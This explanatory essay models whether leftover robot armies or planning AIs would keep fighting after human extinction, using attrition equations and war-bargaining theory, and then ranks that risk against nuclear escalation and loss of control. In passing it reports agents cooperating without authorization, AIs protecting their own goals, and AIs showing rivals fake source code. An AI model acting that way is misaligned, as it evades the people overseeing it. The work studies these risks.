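Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the change in the gap between the two armies:

d(A − B)/dt = (a − f)(A − B)

The result depends on whether a or f is larger. The bigger army destroys more enemy machines, which widens its lead, but it also loses more machines to breakdowns, which narrows the lead. If machines break down faster than they destroy each other, the gap closes and neither side wins.

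With p = 150, a = 0.05 and f = 0.10, both armies hold steady at 1,000 machines. Each month, each army loses 50 machines to the enemy and 100 to breakdowns, and its factory replaces all 150. If one side gets ahead, its lead halves about every 14 months.

Swapping the two rates, to a = 0.10 and f = 0.05, gives the same balance of 1,000 against 1,000, but any lead now doubles in about 14 months. An army of 1,010 would wipe out an army of 990 in less than eight years. The loser's factory would still produce 150 robots a month, but the winner would by then have 2,000, enough to destroy 200 a month, so new robots would be destroyed almost as soon as they were built. This one-sided destruction, which could hardly be called a war, could continue for as long as the factory kept running.

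The balance can hold even if one factory makes more machines than the other. In the first example, the weaker side survives if its factory makes more than half as many machines as the other side's. If the factories make 150 and 100 machines a month, the armies settle at about 1,333 and 333 machines.

In other versions of Lanchester's model, whether a war can last also depends on the assumptions. *Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (2011) adds recruitment and changing public support to a model of a fight between a government and rebels. In one version, a stalemate appears to be stable for some parameter values. In another, with an "opportunistic" population, only victory for one side or the other is stable.

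In the robot model, an endless war needs factories that survive and machines that break down faster than they destroy each other. The numbers are illustrative and were chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The model also depends on unlimited ammunition and materials, constant rates, and machines that never improve or change their tactics. Its most important assumption is that neither side attacks the other's factory. In a real war, generals would make the enemy's robot factories a priority target, so the factories might be destroyed before humans died out.

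In this model, if timers shut down every robot after a month on average but the factories kept running, f would rise to 1 and the armies would shrink to about 143 each. The gap between the armies would also close much faster, so the war would be smaller but harder for either side to win. A stop order meant to end a war therefore has to reach the factories as well as the robots.

### Machines that have to search

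A few hundred robots on a continent would spend most of their time looking for each other. MacKay describes a variant of the model for artillery fire into an area, in which the losses depend on the size of both armies, because a thinly spread enemy is harder to hit. The same should be roughly true of machines that have to search for each other. With equal machines and no factories, the equations become:

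dA/dt = dB/dt = −cAB

Both sides now lose machines at the same rate, so the difference between them never changes. An army of 1,000 beats an army of 800 with 200 left instead of 600. But *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) shows that the losing side only approaches zero and never reaches it. If each robot destroys one enemy every 20 months when there are 1,000 to find, reducing the army of 800 to a single machine takes 42 years, compared with 22 months for the whole battle under the first model. For most of that time neither side would fire a shot, and breakdowns would almost certainly disable both armies first.

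Searching makes a bigger difference once there are factories. Adding production and breakdowns as before gives:

d(A − B)/dt = −f(A − B)

Any lead now shrinks as long as some machines break down, whatever the kill rate. The figures that produced a winner earlier (150 new machines a month, 5% breakdowns, and a kill rate of 0.10 when there are 1,000 enemies) now give a stable war with 1,000 machines on each side. A long war therefore requires machines to break down faster than they kill each other only if they can easily find each other. If they are scattered, it requires only that both factories keep working, which was already the harder requirement.

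The factories in the first stable example would each have to make 1,800 robots a year. Suppose each side had stored 100 tonnes of chips and other hard-to-make parts, enough for 2,500 one-tonne machines at 96% closure. The parts would run out in 17 months. The two armies would then shrink by about 14% a month, and each would have fewer than one machine left a little over five years after the war began. Ten times as many parts would extend the war to nearly 18 years.

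## Whether machines that plan would fight or settle

Two robot armies with fixed orders that allowed only fighting, and stored parts for 2,500 machines each, would fight for a little over five years and leave almost nothing behind. If planning agents commanded the armies, both could foresee this result. Whatever their goals, both could achieve more by sharing the machines and parts than by fighting over them. This is the main objection to the idea that intelligent machines would carry on a war after human extinction.

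The objection applies equally to wars between people, yet people still fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) sets aside irrational leaders and leaders who leave other people to bear the losses from their wars. He asks why two sides would still fight if each sensibly weighed its own possible losses and risks. His question arguably suits planning agents better than it suits governments, because weighing possible losses and risks is all that a planning agent does.

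### What a deal is worth

In Fearon's example, two sides bargain over $100. They can keep any split that they agree on. Either can go to war instead, which costs each side $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole amount. War is therefore worth the following to each side:

0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30

Neither side should accept less than $30, and both gain from any split that gives each of them between $30 and $70. This bargaining range is $40 wide because war would cost the two sides $40 in total.

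More generally, if A wins with probability p, and war costs the two sides cA and cB as shares of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − cA and p + cB. Uneven odds shift this range but don't eliminate it, so the weaker side gets a worse deal but still has no reason to fight. If A had an 80% chance of winning, war would be worth $60 to A and nothing to B, so they could settle on any split that gave A between $60 and $100.

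The less each side loses by fighting, the narrower the range of deals that both would prefer to war. If war cost each side only $5, the range would be $10 wide. Governments count dead soldiers among their losses, whereas a planning agent might count a destroyed robot only as lost equipment. But after human extinction, with the chip factories closed, that equipment might be impossible to replace, so losing a robot could matter more to its army than it would today.

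### When both sides expect to win

The bargaining range can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. If both are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Bargaining can also fail when they are much less confident. If each puts its own chances at 65%, each wants at least $45 and a deal is still possible, but at 75% each wants at least $55, which adds up to more than $100.

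Fearon uses the economist John Harsanyi's argument that fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. A disagreement therefore means that one side knows something the other doesn't. Sharing the information would resolve it, but each side can get a better deal by looking stronger than it is, so neither has much reason to believe the other. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, for example, the Russians underestimated Japan's forces. Japan was willing to compromise, but it could not easily correct the mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe its boasts and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

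In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a conflict between AI systems and people. He expects the two sides to disagree about their chances because AI abilities are hard to measure, no such war has happened before, and AIs and humans may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Only part of this applies to a war among machines. Two armies built for the same war, perhaps with captured examples of each other's equipment, could judge each other's abilities better. But each would have good reason to hide how many of its own machines had broken down with no people left to repair them.

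### Deals that would not last

Two sides can agree about their chances of winning and still fight if one can't trust the other to keep a deal. This problem is clearest when the balance of power is changing.

Suppose two armies are competing for solar farms that supply 100 units of energy a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of the supply. Army B has a 60% chance of winning now, but Army A is building a factory that will raise its chance from 40% to 80% next year. If B fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 units a year. Next year, A could expect 0.8 × 80 = 64 units a year from fighting, so it will accept no less in a settlement, and B will get 36 at most.

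| B's choice | Units in the first year | Units in each later year | Total after six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 48 | 48 | 288 |
| Wait | 100 at most | 36 at most | 280 at most |

If B looks at least six years ahead, it is better off fighting, even if A gives up all the energy in the first year. An even split every year would be better for both, since A can expect only 32 units from a war now. But A cannot commit to accepting 50 units a year once its factory is working.

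Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the condition for this kind of war when both sides are very patient:

Δ(1 − d) > d

Here Δ is the coming change in the chance of winning, and d is the fraction of the prize that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the change has to be larger than 25 percentage points, and in the example it is 40.

Fearon points out that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace terms it will later have to accept, not because it fears a later invasion. Better information would not prevent the war, because neither side is mistaken about anything. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every great-power war from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

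Planning machines might face sudden changes of this kind. Goldstein worries about AI systems that gain new abilities abruptly or improve themselves, though the declining side in his argument is humanity. Between two armies, the danger would come from one improving much faster than the other. An army with the first factory able to copy itself would soon outnumber its rival, so the rival would have a strong reason to destroy the factory while it still could. But few of the robots left after human extinction could build such a factory. Most would be wearing out, which would change the balance slowly enough for the two sides to adjust their deal a little at a time.

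A large advantage to striking first creates a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. In the $100 example, if whichever side attacks first has a 60% chance of winning, each side needs at least $40 not to attack, which halves the bargaining range. If the attacker's chance is 75%, each needs $55 and no stable peace is possible.

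Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first is often large enough to cause a war on its own. European leaders in 1914 apparently believed that this advantage was great, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that July. A cyberattack that disabled a whole robot army at once might give a bigger advantage than anything those leaders had. But it would also end the war almost immediately, so it is a poor explanation for a long war.

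Negotiations are harder when the prize is a source of military power. Human examples include the Golan Heights, which Israel and Syria fought over in 1967. For robots, almost every prize would be like this, because they would mainly want power stations, metal and stores of chips. An army that gave up a depot would be weaker in the next negotiation and might have to give up another. According to Powell, this need not lead to war as long as each concession changes the balance only slightly. An army could probably hand over a few solar panels safely, but perhaps not most of the world's remaining chips.

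Powell also describes how war can start when the balance of power isn't changing. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. In Powell's model, at least one of two very patient sides prefers war if fighting would destroy less than they jointly spend on defence. If two robot armies used 30% of their combined energy supply to guard against each other, and a war would permanently destroy 20% of that supply, at least one of them would do better to try to eliminate the other.

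This argument is strongest for machines that can maintain themselves forever. Machines that expect to break down within a year have little time to benefit from the savings, so they have less reason to fight a war now.

### Stakes that cannot be divided

Two governments might each have ordered their machines to hold the same capital city, and dividing it might satisfy neither side. Fearon thinks such stakes are rarely as indivisible as they look. The sides can take turns, offer something else in exchange or draw lots, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. In the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War, presumably nobody considered letting two princes take turns on the Spanish throne, which would have broken too many conventions. Robots might accept such an arrangement more easily because they would have no subjects to offend.

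Powell takes the point about lotteries further, arguing that war is itself a costly lottery. In the $100 example, a coin toss would give each side the same 50% chance without the $20 cost, so it would be worth $50 to each of them, compared with $30 for a war. Even an agent that prefers a gamble to a certain half would do better with the toss than with war. But the loser of the toss can still choose to fight, so Powell treats indivisible stakes as another commitment problem.

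### How long planning agents would fight

Private information is a better explanation for how wars start than for why they continue, since fighting shows each side how strong the other is. Powell cites a study of civil wars which found that after a few years both sides usually understand each other's strength, tactics and determination. Yet many civil wars go on for much longer than that:

| Type of war | Number of wars | Lasted at least five years | Share |
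|---|---|---|---|
| Between states, 1816–1985 | 78 | 6 | 8% |
| Civil wars that began in 1945–1999 | 123 | 70 | 57% |

Commitment problems probably explain some of this difference. A settlement in a civil war usually requires the rebels to give up their weapons, and they can't enforce its terms afterwards. Two robot armies with their own factories and territory would be more like two states, and could stop shooting without disarming.

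The conditions that allow a machine war to last would also make the war easier for planning agents to end. In the simple model of attrition, a war continues indefinitely only if both armies hold steady, with their factories replacing all losses. Neither side's chance of winning is then rising, so neither needs to attack preventively. After years of fighting, neither would have much left to hide. Fighting to escape the burden of guarding against a rival also makes little sense if neither side can destroy the other. Planning agents could respond to these conditions by settling, unless their goals ruled out a ceasefire, but weapons following fixed orders could not.

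### Machines that inspect each other

Machines might also have ways of making peace that governments lack. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton considers artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AI systems with broad abilities like those of people. He separates conflict in which all the agents would prefer some other outcome from conflict that at least one of them does not mind. The first kind could result from private information, an inability to make binding promises, or a failure to coordinate.

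His solution to the first problem is for agents to copy themselves and let the copies inspect each other. If an army wanted to prove its strength without revealing a secret weapon, the copies could examine everything and send back only what the two sides needed to reach a deal. To make a treaty binding, the agents could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry it out, an idea known as a "value handshake". In the solar farm example, A and B could hand control to a successor that gave each of them 50 units a year, even after A's factory opened.

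In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger consider two AIs that both want to help people. One could switch itself off if their goals were identical, or the two could merge if their goals differed only in detail.

Clifton gives several reasons why this might not work. An agent that spent time making itself easier to inspect could fall behind its rivals. Early AGIs might be able to start a destructive war before they could design a successor or understand how another system works. And an agent's willingness to fight could depend on so many things that others could discover it only by running resource-intensive simulations. Turchin and Denkenberger add that an AI could show its rival fake source code. They expect AIs that can't verify each other's intentions to arm themselves and settle into a cold war, a truce that an accident could end.

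A lack of ability looks like the most serious obstacle to a settlement between robots left over from a human war. An army's planning system might be excellent at moving drones but unable to design a successor. Armies also try to stop enemies from reading captured equipment, so the machines might have encryption and tamper protection that make them harder to inspect.

Inspection does not solve coordination failures either. If each side commits in advance to accepting no less than 60% of the territory, the commitments are incompatible even though neither is a bluff. Clifton suggests fallback commitments, which require agents to bargain again if their first demands clash. He also warns that a greater ability to make binding commitments could worsen conflict, because agents could use it to make threats.

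Goldstein argues that people limit their wars by using focal points, which are obvious places to stop, such as a coastline. He thinks that AIs and humans would share few of these. He illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. Mutual restraint is worth 0.4 to each side, and mutual total war only 0.1. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and its opponent gets 0.3. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice only if a side believes there is more than a 50% chance that the other will show it too.

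Fearon is less worried by games of this kind, because two sides that want the same outcome should be able to arrange it by talking. Robot armies might also have plenty of focal points. Their maps would still show rivers, coasts and the borders of the countries that built them, and an old border could be a convenient place to stop even if nobody lived on either side.

### What would happen to wartime goals

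All these arguments take the machines' goals as given. Human extinction would change the circumstances in which those goals apply and might leave some goals with no purpose.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AIs with very different goals would tend to develop some of the same subgoals, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's later list of such subgoals, which Turchin and Denkenberger summarize, includes protecting one's goals from change. A planning agent judges every action by its current goals, including any action that would change them. An agent that wants to hold a city will expect to hold it less well if it stops caring about the city, so it will usually try to keep that goal.

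An AI built for war might not stay loyal to its side, because an agent protects its final goals, and the war may only have been a means to achieve them. Whether it stays loyal depends largely on the goals its makers actually wrote or trained into it.

| Original goal | What human extinction does to it | Reason to keep fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the country's people | Nobody is left to protect | None |
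| Obey the high command | No new orders arrive | Depends on the last order |
| Control as much territory as possible | Nothing | Yes, but the territory can be divided |
| Destroy the enemy's forces | Nothing | Yes, and no treaty fully satisfies it |

An agent with the first goal could fully achieve it without coming into conflict with the other side. The third goal creates the kind of conflict of interest in Fearon's model, so a deal is possible. Only the last goal makes fighting valuable for its own sake, and it is quite a natural goal to give a military system because destroyed tanks are easier to count than protected people. A careful designer would make the goal expire when the war ends, but somebody would have to decide what counts as the end if no government was left to sign a treaty.

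Agents might not always protect their goals, either. James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström have argued that an AI could have a reason to change its own goals to bargain better. If A could rewrite itself to value keeping its promises, and B could check that it had, B would no longer need to attack before A's factory opened. A would give up some freedom of action in return for a peace that served its original goals better than war. An agent could also become more dangerous by rewriting itself to value revenge, which would make its threats more convincing. In both cases the change is useful only if the other side can see it, so this solution depends on inspection too.

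### Machines that value the enemy's losses

War is puzzling because it is wasteful, but for agents with certain goals it isn't a waste. Clifton's extreme examples are pure spite, in which an agent tries to make another do as badly as possible, and unforgivingness, in which an agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept any settlement but the one it wants. Two unforgiving agents that wanted different settlements could fight for as long as their machines lasted. This is probably the closest that bargaining theory comes to explaining an endless war between planning agents.

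Clifton considers both extremes unlikely, but milder versions also make war more likely. Suppose each side in the $100 example counts every dollar the other ends up with as a loss of 50 cents. Each then needs at least $43.33 to prefer peace, and the bargaining range shrinks from $40 to about $13. If each counts the other's dollar as a full dollar lost, the range shrinks to an even split, which leaves both sides exactly as satisfied as a war would.

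In this example, a deal is impossible only if both agents count the other's dollars as their own losses. If only one does, it will demand more than $50, but an ordinary opponent will accept anything over $30, so a deal is still possible.

Clifton thinks AIs could acquire spiteful preferences in training. If developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents, an agent can succeed by harming the others, even if it also does worse itself. Evolution can favour spite for similar reasons. Military AI seems especially exposed to this, because a war game usually has a winner and a loser, and an obvious way to train an agent is to score it by the difference in losses. A planning agent trained only on such games might keep treating the enemy's losses as its own gains when there was nothing left to win.

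But a system doesn't necessarily end up with the goal it was scored on in training, and commanders would have reasons to want a better one. An army that cared only about relative losses would accept terrible damage as long as the enemy suffered more, which is rarely what a government wants from a war.

### Whether machines would go on arming

Turchin and Denkenberger argue that shared subgoals lead to conflict. In their view, an AI whose goals cover the whole Earth, or have no limit in space or time, will clash with everyone else who wants to shape the future. They expect it to seek military power whatever its final goal, because it will need to defeat its rivals or at least be able to threaten them. They define military power broadly as the means to kill an opponent or change its will without negotiation, together with strategies for winning. They argue that even an AI designed to help people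 would need such means to protect them from other AIs.

Turchin and Denkenberger list an AI's possible enemies as its creators, states, teams working on other AIs, the other AIs themselves, and rivals that might appear later or come from space. Human extinction would remove the first three. They still worry that an AI might never disarm, because it could always imagine a new enemy. They compare such an AI to the Soviet Union, which promised workers a better life but spent an enormous share of its resources on weapons.

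The argument is reasonable for AIs with unlimited goals, but many military systems would have limited ones. A machine whose goal is to defend one island needs enough force to do that, and has no obvious reason to conquer a continent. It might still attack a neighbour that was growing too quickly, for the reasons Powell gives, but its goal alone would not lead it to seek unlimited power.

AIs could arm themselves and still settle. In the simplest version of Fearon's model, both sides want the whole $100 and a deal is still available. Turchin and Denkenberger say that AIs might arm to improve their bargaining position without planning a war. They also quote Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, who predicted in earlier work that rational agents will trade for as long as trade brings them more than force. More weapons would leave more room for a deal if they made war more destructive for both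 sides, but less if they mainly rewarded a surprise attack or were expensive to maintain.

Peace between planning agents would also depend on the weapons they command. Two agents might agree on a border but be unable to reach half of their drones because the radio network had failed. Fighting would then continue between weapons following fixed orders, regardless of the agents' reasons for peace.

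### Evidence from existing AI systems

Experiments on current AI systems can't show whether machines that plan would fight or settle. Language models can play national leaders in a simulated crisis, but they learned from human writing and are playing human roles, usually on behalf of countries full of people. A model that escalates in such a game might be imitating a reckless leader from a novel or a history book. It also loses nothing if its imaginary country is destroyed, so the losses from war, on which the bargaining range depends, exist only in the instructions.

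Some evidence suggests that AI agents can cooperate without being asked to. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that hundreds of agents had acted together without authorization. But working together on a task is much easier than making peace with an enemy, which requires overcoming opposed goals or a fear of attack.

In all such experiments, people choose the goals, supply the electricity and can stop the machines. Researchers could simulate a world without people to see whether agents agreed on borders or attacked each other's factories, but they would have to decide in advance the agents' goals, how much they would lose in a war and whether they could inspect each other. According to bargaining theory, those choices largely determine whether the agents fight.

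## How researchers rank the scenario against other risks from AI

Most research on AI and war aims to help people who will be alive during the war. Nobody would be left to help in a machine war after human extinction, which largely explains why researchers work on other things. No published ranking of AI risks seems to include this scenario, but the usual tests for comparing risks show roughly where it would rank.

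### Four tests

Four questions do most of the work: how likely a risk is, how good the evidence for it is, how much time remains to act, and whether anyone knows a measure that would help. Effective altruists, who try to find out where money and effort do the most good, often use a shorter list. They look for problems that are important, tractable and neglected, and they sometimes write this as a product:

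value of extra work = importance × tractability × neglectedness

Tractability here means how much of the problem extra effort would solve, and neglectedness means how little effort it already gets. Aguirre (2020) uses these criteria in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* to argue for working on such weapons. Almost no one works on machine war after human extinction, but because the criteria are multiplied together, this neglect doesn't raise its priority if another factor is zero.

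The scenario cannot be more likely than human extinction, which is the first of its four conditions. This limit is the probability of extinction from all causes, not just Turchin's 1% estimate for drone swarms, because a pandemic could also leave working robots behind.

Suppose the chance of extinction is 10%, and each of the other three conditions then has a 50% chance of holding. The chance of a machine war is 10% × ⅛, or 1.25%. A policy that reduced the risk from every cause of extinction by a tenth would lower the chance of extinction to 9%. It would also reduce the chance of a machine war by a tenth, even if it was not designed to. Making machine war impossible without reducing the chance of extinction would not save any human lives.

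The evidence is uneven. Researchers can count drones, study mines that stayed active after their wars ended, and read the records of nuclear false alarms. False alarms are especially useful because they expose faults while people can still fix them. If a war started after everyone had died, nobody would be left to fix the faults it exposed. The closest precedent would be robots from two armies fighting on in an area that both armies had left, and nobody seems to have reported a case.

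Any measure has to be in place before the last person dies, and in practice before the factory ships the weapon. Useful measures include self-deactivation, narrower target lists and stop orders that reach the factories. The case for a timer on a mine is already strong because the mine might kill a farmer next year, and the possibility that it might destroy a robot truck after human extinction adds very little to that case.

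### Whether the later war matters

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the bigger difference was between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because the survivors of the 99% war could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time.

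The idea of existential risk rests on similar reasoning. On this view, the whole loss, including all the lives that would have followed, occurs at the moment of extinction. A later war between the remaining machines could make things worse only if something of value was left to lose, such as machines that could feel or other beings the war would affect.

The machines might be able to suffer, but nobody knows what this would take. A mine that responds to a magnetic field almost certainly can't, but a planning agent with a detailed model of itself is harder to rule out. The number of machines would probably be modest, though. In the earlier example of a stable war, each army lost 50 machines a month to the enemy, or 120,000 in total over a century. In a reply to Aguirre's essay, Kyle Bogosian, a former artilleryman who opposes campaigns against autonomous weapons, put deaths in wars involving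 at least one state at 87,000 a year. Even if destroying a robot were as bad as a human death, a century of machine war would be about as bad as a year and a half of human war at that rate.

Robots on the battlefield might not be the only ones to suffer. An AI might run huge numbers of copies of itself, or threaten to make other minds suffer to get its way. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works mainly to prevent suffering on a very large scale, studies conflict between AIs largely for this reason. A threat has to be terrible to be effective, and if bargaining fails, an AI may carry it out. This could happen whether or not humans were still alive.

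*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) presents several conditions that must hold for such work to be effective. The question is sensible because capable AIs might avoid damaging conflicts without help, and later developers might undo whatever researchers achieve today. The paper's reasons for concern apply to planning agents with broad abilities, and hardly apply to two fleets of drones with old target lists.

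A machine war could also do more damage than human extinction alone if self-copying machines carried it to other stars and destroyed civilizations there. Leftover weapons are very far from being able to do this, since they could not even make their own chips. Someone who multiplies tiny probabilities by enormous stakes might still rank the possibility highly. But an AI that spread peacefully and used up the same planets could do comparable harm, so this is mainly an argument for worrying about uncontrolled AI.

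A machine war could harm other life on Earth. The effect on animals is hard to predict because they would also be free of people. The demilitarized zone between North and South Korea is full of mines, yet it has become a refuge for cranes and other wildlife. Another intelligent species might also evolve, because Earth should remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years and our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only about six or seven million years ago. A machine war that ran out of parts after five years, or even 18, would have ended long before then. The nuclear or biological war that killed humanity would be a much greater threat to any successor.

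The machines could also be the successor. If planning agents built a civilization with lives worth living, some of the value that extinction put at risk would survive, and a war could destroy it. Philosophers disagree about how much a civilization without people would be worth. For anyone who values it highly, preventing this war might be nearly as important as preventing human extinction. This would also be one of the few reasons to work on the problem separately, for example by designing AIs that can make and keep agreements.

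### How AI could lead to nuclear war

Nuclear war meets the four tests much better. Maas and colleagues, who doubted that drone swarms could soon cause a global catastrophe, think military AI is much more dangerous when combined with nuclear weapons. They cite an estimate that the American war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the target countries. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear planning, later recalled projections of up to 600 million deaths worldwide, including in neutral and allied countries.

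Those projections left out the effect of smoke on the climate. One estimate in the chapter is that a war with only 100 weapons could reduce American and Chinese maize and wheat harvests by 20–40% for five years and put up to 2 billion people at risk of starvation. Some scientists dispute the climate models. The chapter also cites analyses in which humanity survives a collapse that kills more than 99.99% of people, which fits the doubts about extinction in the RAND study. Nuclear war is therefore clearly a global catastrophic risk, but it is less clear that it is an existential one.

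A government might start a nuclear war deliberately because it believed it could win. The chapter also describes three unintentional kinds of escalation. In inadvertent escalation, leaders act on false information. Accidental escalation happens without a proper decision, through some combination of human and technical failures. In catalytic escalation, a third party provokes a war between two others, for instance by interfering with their command systems. AI could contribute to these in six ways.

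A government could let an AI authorize a nuclear launch, or choose targets without human supervision after a launch order. According to the chapter, few governments seem interested. Senior American defence officials have promised to keep a human involved, and Chinese programmes do not appear to focus on automated launch. Training an AI to find mobile missile launchers is also difficult because there are few reliable pictures of them. The danger is a false alarm that no person can question. In September 1983, a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was an error.

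Even if people keep the final decision, AI could speed up a war so much that they have to rush that decision. Leaders may feel they have no time to check a warning if they believe the other side's AI can find and destroy their missiles within minutes, whether or not it can.

Armed forces could keep AI out of nuclear command and still depend on it in the electricity grid, the computers that deliver intelligence, or the vehicles that carry warheads. A ban on AI in launch decisions would not cover these uses.

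AI can produce convincing disinformation and make it harder for a government to tell what is happening. Someone who wanted two nuclear powers to fight could exploit this.

AI could help attackers break into nuclear command systems. Some communication systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so a cyberattack meant to disrupt conventional forces could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. The victim might also blame the wrong country. In 2022, Maas and colleagues knew of no evidence that states were systematically using AI for cyberattacks, but AI systems have since become much better at breaking into computers.

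Countries hide nuclear missiles on submarines so that they can retaliate after a surprise attack. If cheap naval drones could follow the submarines, one side might be tempted to strike first, and the other might fear this and strike even earlier. Competition could also lead governments to use AI systems before they are safe.

The chapter gives no probabilities for these routes, and adding them up would make little sense because the routes overlap. A cyberattack, for example, could both plant false information and leave leaders only minutes to respond. Adding safeguards does not always help, since a more complicated system can fail in ways its operators don't understand.

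Still, governments can set limits on AI in launch systems, test for weaknesses, talk to rivals and negotiate arms control, and people would be alive to see whether these measures worked. Some of this has become harder since Maas and colleagues wrote their paper. The United States and Russia had by then extended New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, but it expired in February 2026.

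### Accidents, misuse and loss of control

Conventional robots could also start a war by accident. Aguirre points out that commanders need to predict what their own weapons will do, but a weapon that is predictable to its owner may also be predictable to the enemy, who can then trap it. Armies that expect to fight other robots therefore have a reason to make their weapons less predictable. When two such forces meet, they may react to each other in ways that nobody foresaw and faster than anyone can intervene.

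Bogosian accepts that robots could make fighting spread faster. But he argues that a clash with no human deaths would be easier to settle, since a government can accept money for a lost machine but not for dead soldiers. This is plausible for a skirmish at sea, but much less reassuring if the robots are near nuclear submarines or a city.

There is already plenty of evidence of misuse. KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that, according to the United Nations, drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026. People still controlled these drones remotely. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told KPBS that individuals and criminal groups could easily buy or build some autonomous weapons. Maas and colleagues also consider drones that spread chemical or biological agents or attack nuclear power stations, but note that attacks on infrastructure don't seem to require autonomous weapons.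 Misuse ranks highly because it is happening and police, armies and manufacturers can do something about it, even though the deaths fall far short of extinction.

An AI that escaped human control and pursued its own goals could threaten everyone, so many AI safety researchers rank loss of control near the top of their lists of risks. The evidence is indirect. Existing systems sometimes achieve their stated goals in ways their designers never intended, and METR found in August 2026 that agents had cooperated without permission. Neither behavior is close to a takeover, but nobody has a reliable way to guarantee that a much more capable AI would stay under control. Researchers can at least test current systems. Progress on control would also reduce the chance of a machine war after human extinction, because it would make extinction less likely and make it easier to give AI systems orders that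 expire.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote for governments, does not rank risks, but its contents show which ones get official attention. It covers general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, and discusses misuse, malfunctions (including loss of control) and effects on society, such as lost jobs. It has no chapter on autonomous weapons or on war between AI systems, partly because a drone's targeting software may be a narrow system rather than a general-purpose one, so the omission does not mean that the experts think such weapons are safe.

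### Whether autonomous weapons distract from advanced AI

People who worry about advanced AI disagree about whether to spend time on autonomous weapons. In 2017 Bogosian advised effective altruists not to campaign against them. He argued that AI would be useful almost everywhere, so restricting one or two military uses would do little to slow a race to build it. Arms control also seems to work only for weapons that countries don't consider vital. And a superintelligent AI would not need to take over anyone's robot army, because it could manipulate people, hack other systems or build robots of its own.

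Bogosian even saw a benefit in military AI, because machines built to kill have to meet strict standards, and the methods engineers develop to test them could make other AI systems safer. He disclosed that he had just begun a research proposal for the US Army Research Office, but said he had formed his opinions before then.

His point about superintelligence is strong and also applies to machine war. A ban on today's drones would not stop a planning agent from building new ones after human extinction. But it could reduce the number of fixed-order weapons left behind, and limiting those weapons is also how a ban would help most while people are alive.

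Three years later, Aguirre argued for working on autonomous weapons, before he had read Bogosian's posts. His main argument is that governments will eventually need to agree on limits for artificial general intelligence, and that learning how will take time. Autonomous weapons raise many of the same problems, including secrecy, arms races and unpredictable behaviour. Organisations that already write rules for AI, such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tend to leave out military questions because this makes agreement easier. Aguirre thinks autonomous weapons offer military powers the easiest chance to practise agreeing on limits, since the public and most AI researchers dislike them and few companies depend on selling them.

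Bogosian and Aguirre debated this in the comments. Bogosian doubted that the treaty banning antipersonnel mines offered many lessons for governing advanced AI, and he expected defence companies to lobby for autonomous weapons once the weapons became useful. He thought governments would find it easier to agree on supercomputers or civilian AI. Aguirre replied that the Biological Weapons Convention was a better comparison, and that an agreement on something armies didn't care about would prove little.

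A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk* expected that a weapons treaty would not meaningfully improve either military AI or the development of advanced AI. He also worried that it would use up countries' and companies' goodwill toward global rules. That worry depends on goodwill being fixed, but goodwill might grow if a treaty succeeded, as Aguirre hopes. There is little evidence either way.

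Aguirre also estimates that a large nuclear war would kill between 1 billion and 7 billion people in its first year, and cites estimates of 0.5% to 20% for the chance of one over the next few decades. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth of its value, the expected death toll would rise by between 500,000 and about 150 million. Bogosian thought the lower figures were more realistic. He calculated that if automation prevented a quarter of deaths in war, it would save about 650,000 people over 30 years (87,000 × 0.25 × 30). He accepted that a 10% rise in the nuclear risk would still outweigh this, but thought that assumption too pessimistic.

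The table shows how large the rise would have to be to cancel out the 650,000 lives. The first and last rows use the two ends of Aguirre's ranges, and the middle row is an illustration.

| Chance of nuclear war | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Rise in the chance that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 billion | 5 million | 13% |
| 5% | 3 billion | 150 million | 0.4% |
| 20% | 7 billion | 1.4 billion | 0.05% |

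In the middle row, the chance of nuclear war would only have to rise from 5% to 5.02%. Nobody can measure it that precisely, so the answer hardly depends on Bogosian's estimate of lives saved and depends almost entirely on whether autonomous weapons make nuclear war more or less likely. If they made it even slightly less likely, the same arithmetic would favour Bogosian. He recommends examining the recent arguments about escalation carefully, because people have a poor record of predicting the effects of new weapons.

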